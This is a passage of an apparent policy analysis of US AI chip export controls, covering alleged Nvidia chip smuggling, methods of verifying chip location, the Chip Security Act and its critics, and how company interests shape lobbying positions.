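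The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, are less settled. According to International Business Times UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025, officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the next month. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

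The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation involving Megaspeed. Reports of the December hearing mention no charges against the company, and prosecutors haven't publicly charged Alice Huang, a former executive. Megaspeed says it obeys export laws and will cooperate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating.

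### What Huang said in 2025 and 2026

While Nvidia was seeking licences to sell to China in 2025, Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and, on another occasion, that Nvidia's customers "monitor themselves very carefully" (Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026)). On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

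Huang's earlier claim was too strong even when he made it. He told the committee that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", but also that he had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024. An investigation isn't proof, and he may have believed nothing was wrong, but the New York Times had already reported vendors openly selling H100s in a Shenzhen market. Warren and her Republican colleague Jim Banks wrote in March 2026 that Huang's statements "were contradicted by reporting available at the time".

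Huang now blames chip smuggling on a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centres, and he says it happens "somewhere down the road". In written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to customers it suspected of diverting them to China (Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*).

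The value of that assurance depends on how hard Nvidia looked for suspicious customers. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, lawmakers said Huang had described Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he wasn't. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game chip company (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

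Nvidia also argues that smuggling is "a losing proposition" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. But H200 server prices have tripled in mainland China, which suggests that buyers are willing to go without that support.

### How to check where a chip is

GPS is a poor way to track AI chips. Satellite signals may not reach inside a data centre, and anyone can fake them for about $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS recommends timing a message instead. A "landmark" server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond and the message has to go both ways, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* km away.

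Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in a nearby Malaysian data centre. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km, so it can't be in China. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make the reply travel faster than light, and delaying it only makes the chip look farther away.

Methods like this can locate a chip to within anywhere from about 10 km to 1,000 km, according to IAPS. That is usually enough to rule out China, but not for a data centre near the Chinese border unless there is a server very close by. Detours and queues also slow internet traffic. If the checkers assume this delay for every message, a smuggler with a private fibre line can send messages faster than assumed and make a distant chip look near. Assuming the fastest possible speed prevents this, but requires servers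 closer to the chips.

A smuggler who copied a chip's secret key could have a computer in Malaysia answer location checks for a chip in Shanghai. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems keep checking that they are still together, so a thief would have to move the whole group.

Neither approach works on a computer that isn't plugged in. Huang told senators that customers often leave the machines in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, which gives a dishonest buyer plenty of time to send them elsewhere. A chip's failure to come online is a good reason to send an inspector, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

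Inspectors can open boxes and count chips, but only on the day they visit and only if the customer lets them. Nvidia tried this at Megaspeed. Huang said Megaspeed seemed reluctant to have every box checked, and Teter then put the company on the no-sell list, The Korea Times reports. Tips from insiders could help where inspections fail. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* discusses a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, under which informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected.

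### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Data-centre operators install a program that reports on the condition and inventory of their GPUs. Nvidia estimates the chips' location from how long they take to communicate with its servers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features for proving their identity than Hopper chips do.

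Installing Nvidia's location-tracking software was voluntary at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this limited the software's usefulness against smugglers, who would not install it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some neoclouds outside the United States to use the software to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia hasn't said how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

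The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, far fewer than the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The new requirement also leaves out distributors and ordinary businesses, which smugglers can use as cover. A shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment has less reason to cooperate with Nvidia than a neocloud that wants more chips next year.

### The Chip Security Act and its critics

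The Chip Security Act would extend tracking to nearly all advanced data-centre chips that leave the United States. The most detailed recent text is Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which one of the bill's sponsors offered in June as an addition to the defence bill. The version that Congress finally votes on may differ. The June text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way of checking whether anyone has diverted an exported chip, and accepts four kinds:

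- regular audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- certificates from an American company, its subsidiary or another trusted firm that it has kept control of the chips
- signal timing, using trusted landmark servers
- any other method that the department finds reliable.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The text covers new exports. It covers chips already abroad only if someone sends them to another country or transfers them within the country they are in. It would therefore not cover the 16 A800s that, according to CNBC, a Chinese satellite company used to train an image-analysis model. Nvidia says it stopped selling that chip in 2023 and that its shipments to Chinese customers complied with the rules.

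The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill. In March 2026 it objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", which it also called complex and costly (SIA (2026)). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says working prototypes exist on H100s. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google already tracks the chips in its own data centres.

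Fleet Intelligence largely refutes the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate, but it doesn't show that tracking works against a determined smuggler. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware needn't be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. That seems a sensible standard for the bill, since a failed check would lead to an investigation rather than a shutdown.

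Cost is a weak objection to signal timing. IAPS estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 30 H200s. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found signal timing to be the cheapest of the permitted methods. Audits need staff and travel, so they will cost more, and exporters will have paperwork whichever method they use. Data centres kept offline for security would have to rely on audits or certificates.

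Security is a better reason for caution. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that American and allied governments use the same chips, and that an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking system could locate those chips or even disable them. The Center also worried that officials would eventually demand a kill switch, because an earlier Senate version of the bill would have required them to study ways of changing how illegally obtained chips work.

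Supporters reply that tracking software can run separately from a customer's AI work, without access to it. They also say that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the June text states only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to a chip. It also lets the department require stronger mechanisms later.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking GPU location, has no kill switch (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*). This shows that a chipmaker can offer tracking without remote shutdown. The software may still have flaws, but Nvidia evidently considers the risk acceptable for its customers.

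The industry also worries that foreign buyers will lose trust in American chips. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies that its chips have such backdoors. Congress hadn't passed a tracking law, so talk of one was enough to cause trouble. But Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and may have welcomed the excuse.

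Buyers in friendly countries may be easier to persuade if tracking gets them more chips. Supporters argue that without tracking, Washington has to choose between tolerating smuggling and restricting whole countries, as it did with Malaysia and its neighbours in November 2026. But the June text only asks officials to recommend where they could relax the rules for tracked chips, so foreign customers would have to accept tracking before knowing whether they would get anything in return. Nvidia's product doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse now that Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds, but not American ones, to use the product.

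### Chips that stay where they should

Tracking doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in a foreign data centre. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check and audit while engineers in Beijing use it to train a model. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law similarly notes that a server in Singapore could be part of Google's cloud or belong to a Chinese shell company.

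To detect this, officials need to know who the customers are. Cloud companies can check who a customer is and who owns it, and their billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari also cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when they split a training run between providers.

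Dividing the work among providers also makes a customer look smaller to each of them. If four providers each rent a Chinese developer 700 H100s, each sees a cluster just below the new limit of about 750. Together they supply 2,800 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Training across separate sites is slower and harder, but a location check on all 2,800 chips would find nothing wrong.

Congress is considering a separate bill on remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over chip rental, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Even with that authority, officials would depend on cloud companies to find out who is behind each account.

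## How far do the companies' interests explain their positions?

A company's business usually predicts its position on export controls. Nvidia and AMD sell chips and have opposed tighter controls. Anthropic and OpenAI buy computing power, compete with Chinese models, and want tighter controls. Business interests predict the positions of the large cloud companies less well, and they don't explain why Anthropic keeps fighting a supplier that has also invested in it.

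### What each company stands to gain or lose

| | Sells | Buys | Effect of tighter controls on China | Benefit from forecasts of high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | AI chips and systems | Factory capacity, memory | Loses sales in China and to foreign data centres with Chinese customers | Larger orders, a higher share price, more valuable stakes in its customers |
| **AMD** | AI chips | Factory capacity, memory | Loses sales in China | More buyers looking for a second supplier |
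| **Anthropic** | Models | Chips, cloud capacity | Slower Chinese rivals, perhaps a shorter wait for chips | Easier to raise money for its contracts |
| **OpenAI** | Models | Chips, cloud capacity | The same as Anthropic | Easier to raise money, and a stronger case for federal help with energy |
| **Microsoft** | Cloud, software | Chips | Perhaps a shorter wait for chips, but fewer customers abroad | Justifies its spending |
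| **Amazon** | Cloud, its own chips | Chips, factory capacity | The same as Microsoft, plus a more valuable stake in Anthropic | Justifies its spending and raises the value of that stake |
| **Google** | Cloud, its own chips, models | Chips, factory capacity | The same as Amazon, plus slower Chinese rivals | The same as Amazon |
| **Meta** | Advertising, some spare computing capacity | Chips | Slower Chinese rivals, perhaps a shorter wait for chips | Justifies its spending, but keeps chips expensive |
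| **ASML** | Chipmaking machines | Components | Loses sales and maintenance work in China | Chipmakers build more factories |

In the next table, "silent" means that news coverage gives no position of the company's own. The company may still have lobbied in private.

| | What it has said | What it has lobbied for |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | Controls help Huawei; since 30 November 2026, open to "appropriate limits" | Against the GAIN AI Act; changes to the OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts |
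| **AMD** | Controls could speed up China's chip industry | The same changes to the two 2026 bills |
| **Anthropic** | Selling China advanced chips is dangerous | For the GAIN AI Act and all three 2026 bills |
| **OpenAI** | Supports strong controls, but rarely talks about them | Tighter controls, in private, by November 2026 |
| **Microsoft** | Denying customers American technology sends them to other suppliers | Against the Diffusion Rule, for the GAIN AI Act; silent on the 2026 bills |
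| **Amazon** | Silent in public | For the GAIN AI Act, in private; silent on the 2026 bills |
| **Google** | Silent | Silent, but belongs to a trade group that opposes the 2026 bills |
| **Meta** | Silent | Silent |
| **ASML** | Expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue from China | Silent |

The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* noted that Meta and Google had not commented on the GAIN AI Act when Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported it. Neither company has made its own statement on the three bills of 2026.

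It is hard to test whether the companies' interests explain their positions on compute demand, because all nine benefit when people expect high demand. Anthropic has about $895 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO*, and will struggle to pay for them unless demand keeps growing. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to help the country add 100 gigawatts of energy capacity a year, nearly twice what the country added in 2024. Building that much would make sense only if demand for AI were expected to keep growing. Huawei's founder predicted a surplus of computing power, but that forecast also suited his business, so self-interest could explain either prediction.

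### How the companies lobbied over the three bills

In January 2026, Republicans quarrelled over the OVERWATCH Act, which Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had proposed. The activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" because it would take power from President Trump. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported that Mast dismissed the criticism as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points". Trump's adviser David Sacks endorsed a post by one of the bill's critics.

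Nvidia and AMD both had something to lose immediately from the January version of the bill. According to Lawfare, it gave Congress oversight of exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which the administration had just made easier to sell to China. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills, reports that Mast's committee passed it by 42 to 2 on 21 January and passed the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 on 26 March.

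In June, Mike Flynn testified to the Senate Banking Committee for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of 80 companies. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), he argued that compulsory chip tracking would feed foreign fears about American technology, such as the European worry about a "kill switch" in cloud services. He wanted Congress to leave technical limits to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can change them quickly, and to raise the agency's budget by 90 per cent.

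But Flynn wanted stricter controls on chipmaking tools if allies adopted them too. He complained that foreign toolmakers could sell China machines that American companies couldn't. The MATCH Act is meant to fix this, but ITI still opposed it, probably because the bill has Washington impose its own rules on allied companies after a period of negotiation.

By mid-July, senators had put all three bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defence bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) says that this version shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months, and that the companies' lobbying differed from bill to bill. Semafor reported that in August conservative groups wrote in support of the package, while the White House and the technology industry opposed it.

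ITI wrote to the House and Senate armed services committees in early September, asking them to remove all three bills. It called even 18 months "an eternity". Anthropic, which supported the bills, then left the association, Axios' *Scoop* reported on 8 September. ITI's spokesperson said Anthropic left because of the members' "broad consensus position" against passing the bills in this way.

That consensus was weaker than it sounded. OpenAI was a member of ITI, and two months later it told lawmakers that it supported tighter controls. ITI had explained in an earlier letter on chip exports that it was giving its members' collective opinion and wasn't speaking for any single company. Google's membership is therefore poor evidence of what Google thinks.

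Late that month Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to drop provisions based on the OVERWATCH Act and change the Chip Security Act, according to a Politico report summarised by Asianet Newsable. They didn't ask for the repeal of every control on China. Both companies had good access to the administration. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and AMD's Lisa Su had sat at Trump's table the week before, at the state dinner for Xi Jinping.

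Politico reported on 20 October that OpenAI had grown quieter about chip sales. On 5 November the company announced its blueprint calling for stronger controls, and on 12 November Bloomberg reported its private support. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI had been considering the measures for months and was reluctant at first. Huang also resigned on 12 November, a week after the blueprint, so OpenAI didn't wait for his resignation before calling for stronger controls.

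Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, gave the last approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing at which Huang testified. The Business Times reported only minimal late changes. One helps ASML and other toolmakers, which will need American permission to service restricted machines in China but won't face an outright ban.

In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got the GAIN AI Act removed from the defence bill. The scandal over Huang made that harder to repeat in 2026. But the companies were already losing before the scandal, since the committee votes and the July amendment came months earlier.

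### What they spent

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million in federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Infobae explains that these figures aren't fully comparable because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two used the lobbying law's. The tax definition can include money spent on state legislation and on appeals to the public, so the $40,000 difference between Nvidia and Anthropic doesn't show which of them spent more on lobbying Congress.

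The amounts in the three reports add up to $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the total at about $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods.

These totals cover more than the chip dispute. Anthropic also lobbied on children's online safety and on who should pay for data centres' electricity, while Nvidia's subjects included 6G networks and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Both companies listed export controls, but UA.News doesn't include them among OpenAI's subjects, which fits Politico's account that OpenAI had gone quiet.

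Both sides have quickly increased their lobbying spending. Nvidia's rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But they have only caught up with older companies. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

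At the December hearing, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Senator Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his GAIN AI Act. That would be five sixths of all the lobbying spending Nvidia reported for 2025. Nvidia was also trying to get the H20 ban lifted that year, so Banks's figure probably included lobbying on other subjects, but he was right that Nvidia had fought the bill. Huang said he didn't recall calling the bill "detrimental" to the United States, but he had said so to reporters a year earlier.

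Lobbying is very cheap compared with what is at stake. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 1,100 times the $2.15 million it spent on lobbying in the third quarter. At its usual gross margin of about 75 per cent, those sales earned $1.8 billion in gross profit. The lobbying makes commercial sense if it raises the chance of keeping one such quarter of sales by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point. These sums are weak evidence of how strongly anyone at Nvidia or Anthropic believes in their company's position.

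### Does interest predict position?

Commercial interests explain the positions of companies with one main business. The chip sellers opposed the OVERWATCH Act, and the two developers that compete with Chinese models came to support tighter controls. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that GeoComply, whose business is checking locations, signed a letter in favour of the Chip Security Act, while the chipmakers' association strongly opposed it.

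Microsoft lobbied against the Diffusion Rule and then for the GAIN AI Act, although both restricted chip exports. Its interests may explain the difference, because the Diffusion Rule would have limited where it could put its data centres, while the GAIN AI Act would have made it easier for the company to get chips and send them abroad.

A better version of the theory is that companies support controls when the burden falls on someone else. This fits Microsoft's position, ITI's request for limits on foreign toolmakers, and Anthropic's support for three bills that would burden it very little.

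Self-interest could explain almost any position Microsoft took, because it has so many businesses that one of them will benefit from nearly any policy. If it had opposed the GAIN AI Act, people would have said that it was afraid of offending Nvidia. Even the obvious explanation, that Microsoft wanted the chips, is weaker than it seems. In 2024 and 2025 developers ran short of electricity more often than chips, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Microsoft may have wanted the freedom to export chips more than priority in buying them.

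It is more informative to look at companies whose interests changed and see whether their positions changed too.

Dario Amodei published his case for export controls in January 2025. That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to take up to a gigawatt of computing capacity based on Nvidia's chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia To Invest Up To $15 Billion In Anthropic*. The deal gave Anthropic a good reason not to antagonize Nvidia, but Amodei argued against selling chips to China again in January 2026 and took the argument to the Senate in February.

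This shows that Amodei kept his view despite a strong interest in dropping it. He may still have had a commercial motive when he formed it, because Anthropic already needed chips in January 2025 and DeepSeek had just released a competing model. But the commercial threat was much smaller then, before Chinese models gained a large share of American business use on OpenRouter.

OpenAI's record fits the theory better. It supported "strict export controls" in March 2025. Later that year Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which, according to Georgetown University's CSET, would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. OpenAI then said little about China until November 2026. Fear of upsetting Nvidia could explain the silence, but not why OpenAI ended it while Nvidia was still guaranteeing up to $105 billion for its Ohio campus. OpenAI may have cared more about electricity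 in 2025, or decided in 2026 that the bills were going to pass anyway.

Nvidia was already selling AI chips to China when the controls began, so its position can't be compared with one it held before it had a financial interest in them. Its position softened in November 2026, when it was telling investors to expect no revenue from China and Congress was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Either circumstance is enough to explain the change, even if Huang's view of Huawei stayed the same.

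### Investors on both sides

The companies have also invested in each other. In November 2026, seven of them pledged to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its stock-market listing. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists pledges of $10 billion each from Nvidia and Google, $2.5 billion from AMD, and smaller amounts from Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Most of the seven supply Anthropic with chips, parts of chips or cloud services. Reports of the talks with Nvidia first appeared in September, the same month Anthropic left ITI over bills that Nvidia opposed.

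These stakes give Nvidia little reason to agree with Anthropic about China. At a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, $10 billion buys less than 1 per cent of the company. If tighter controls made Anthropic a tenth more valuable, Nvidia would gain $1 billion on those shares, once. That is less than it earned from China in a single quarter. (The shares it agreed to buy in 2025 would add to the gain.)

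Amazon and Google have far more at stake. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that they would together own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic after the listing, worth $260 billion to $290 billion. A 10 per cent rise in Anthropic's value would add at least $26 billion to their holdings. On that basis, they should be Anthropic's most vocal allies in Washington, but neither has publicly supported the three bills. Perhaps they doubt that controls would help Anthropic that much, or they don't want a fight with the White House and with Nvidia, whose chips they still need.

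These shares carry no votes, but suppliers can still put pressure on a customer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and that 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An investor can also back out. When Huang resigned, an analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s $10bn bet on Anthropic IPO, and chip guarantees behind AI borrowings* warned that Nvidia's board might reconsider the size or timing of its pledge.

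The conflict of interest is more serious for claims about demand. Nvidia sells the chips, owns shares in the companies that buy them, and guarantees some of the loans and rents that pay for the chips. If people stop believing in high demand, it loses in all three ways. Amazon and Google are in a similar position with Anthropic. So a supplier's stated confidence in a developer's growth, or a developer's in its supplier's forecasts, shouldn't count as independent evidence.

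### What each side accuses the other of

David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, and others said in July 2026 that Anthropic was lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, had supported a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Huang and Nadella signed it. Anthropic didn't, Shepard and Eastland report, because Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that open models make safeguards easier to develop.

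Anthropic openly wants Chinese developers held back, but its reasons are disputed. OpenAI also makes most of its money from closed models and would gain from weaker open ones, but it supported the letter, so commercial interest alone didn't decide the companies' positions. Chip controls don't hurt Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, which would benefit from them just as much.

Amodei's other proposals are mixed evidence of self-interest. He wants mandatory safety tests for everyone's models, including his own, though a rich company can afford the tests more easily than a small one. He has also urged lawmakers to tax ultra-wealthy AI executives, according to Axios, and that would cost him money.

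The opposite charge, that Nvidia puts sales before security, has more evidence behind it. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, although newspapers had already published some. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes a campaign that year in which Nvidia attacked its critics' motives, presenting rules proposed by Republicans as left-wing paranoia spread by "doomers". Nvidia had as much as $50 billion of sales in China at stake over the following year.

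Nvidia can fairly reply that the government approved the H200 sales, and that deciding what is safe to export is the government's job. But Nvidia lobbied hard over that decision, which weakens this defence.

Some of the suspicion goes too far. The Korea Times reports that John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, said he wanted to find out how the woman in the Huang scandal had "influenced Nvidia's philosophy". Congress has good reason to ask about her company's purchases. But Nvidia would want to sell chips even without a foreign agent's influence, and AMD, which had no such scandal, lobbied for the same changes.

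### What a motive does and doesn't show

People who don't sell chips or AI models also disagree about export controls. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, shares some of Huang's doubts about them, and David Feith, a former government official, shares most of Amodei's case for them. If Huang's argument about Huawei is wrong, it is wrong because Chinese factories are short of parts and would sell everything they made anyway, not because of Nvidia's profits. Someone who distrusts Amodei can still check the arithmetic in his reasoning about training costs.

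A company's motives matter when outsiders cannot check its statements, because motives affect how likely the company would be to make those statements if they were false.

Nvidia's denial that its sales to China delay American orders is weaker evidence than the same finding from an auditor would be, because Nvidia would almost certainly deny causing delays either way. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the sales cause no delays. If Nvidia would deny causing delays 95 per cent of the time when the denial was true and 85 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing the denial should raise that estimate to about 53 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.80). If an auditor would report no delays 95 per cent of the time when that was true and 10 per cent of the time when it was false, the auditor's report should raise the estimate from 50 to about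 90 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.05).

By the same reasoning, an admission that hurts the speaker deserves extra weight. Denying smuggling in 2025 served Huang's interests, so his admission of it in December 2026 probably reflects what he believed.

Several important claims in the dispute still depend on trust:

| Claim | Who benefits if people believe it | What would let outsiders check it |
|---|---|---|
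| Nvidia fills orders first come, first served, and doesn't favour the highest bidder | Nvidia | Its order book and delivery dates |
| Nvidia sold no restricted chips to customers it suspected of diverting them | Nvidia | Its compliance records and internal messages |
| Cloud companies have $2.5 trillion of signed work waiting | Nvidia, cloud companies | The contracts, including their cancellation terms |
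| Models of a given quality become about four times cheaper to train each year | Anthropic, because DeepSeek then looks less exceptional | The training costs of Claude models |
| Chinese developers keep up largely through distillation and loopholes in the controls | Anthropic, OpenAI | Account logs and the Chinese companies' training records |
| American developers would use a longer lead to work more carefully | OpenAI, Anthropic | A public commitment made before they have the lead |
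| Huawei's large systems make up for its weaker chips | Huawei | Independent tests on real AI work |

The US government could check the first two claims. BIS, for example, could ask to see the order book behind the certificate it requires from H200 exporters. The claim about distillation is harder to check because much of the evidence is in China, but Anthropic and OpenAI could still let independent investigators examine the account logs behind their accusations.
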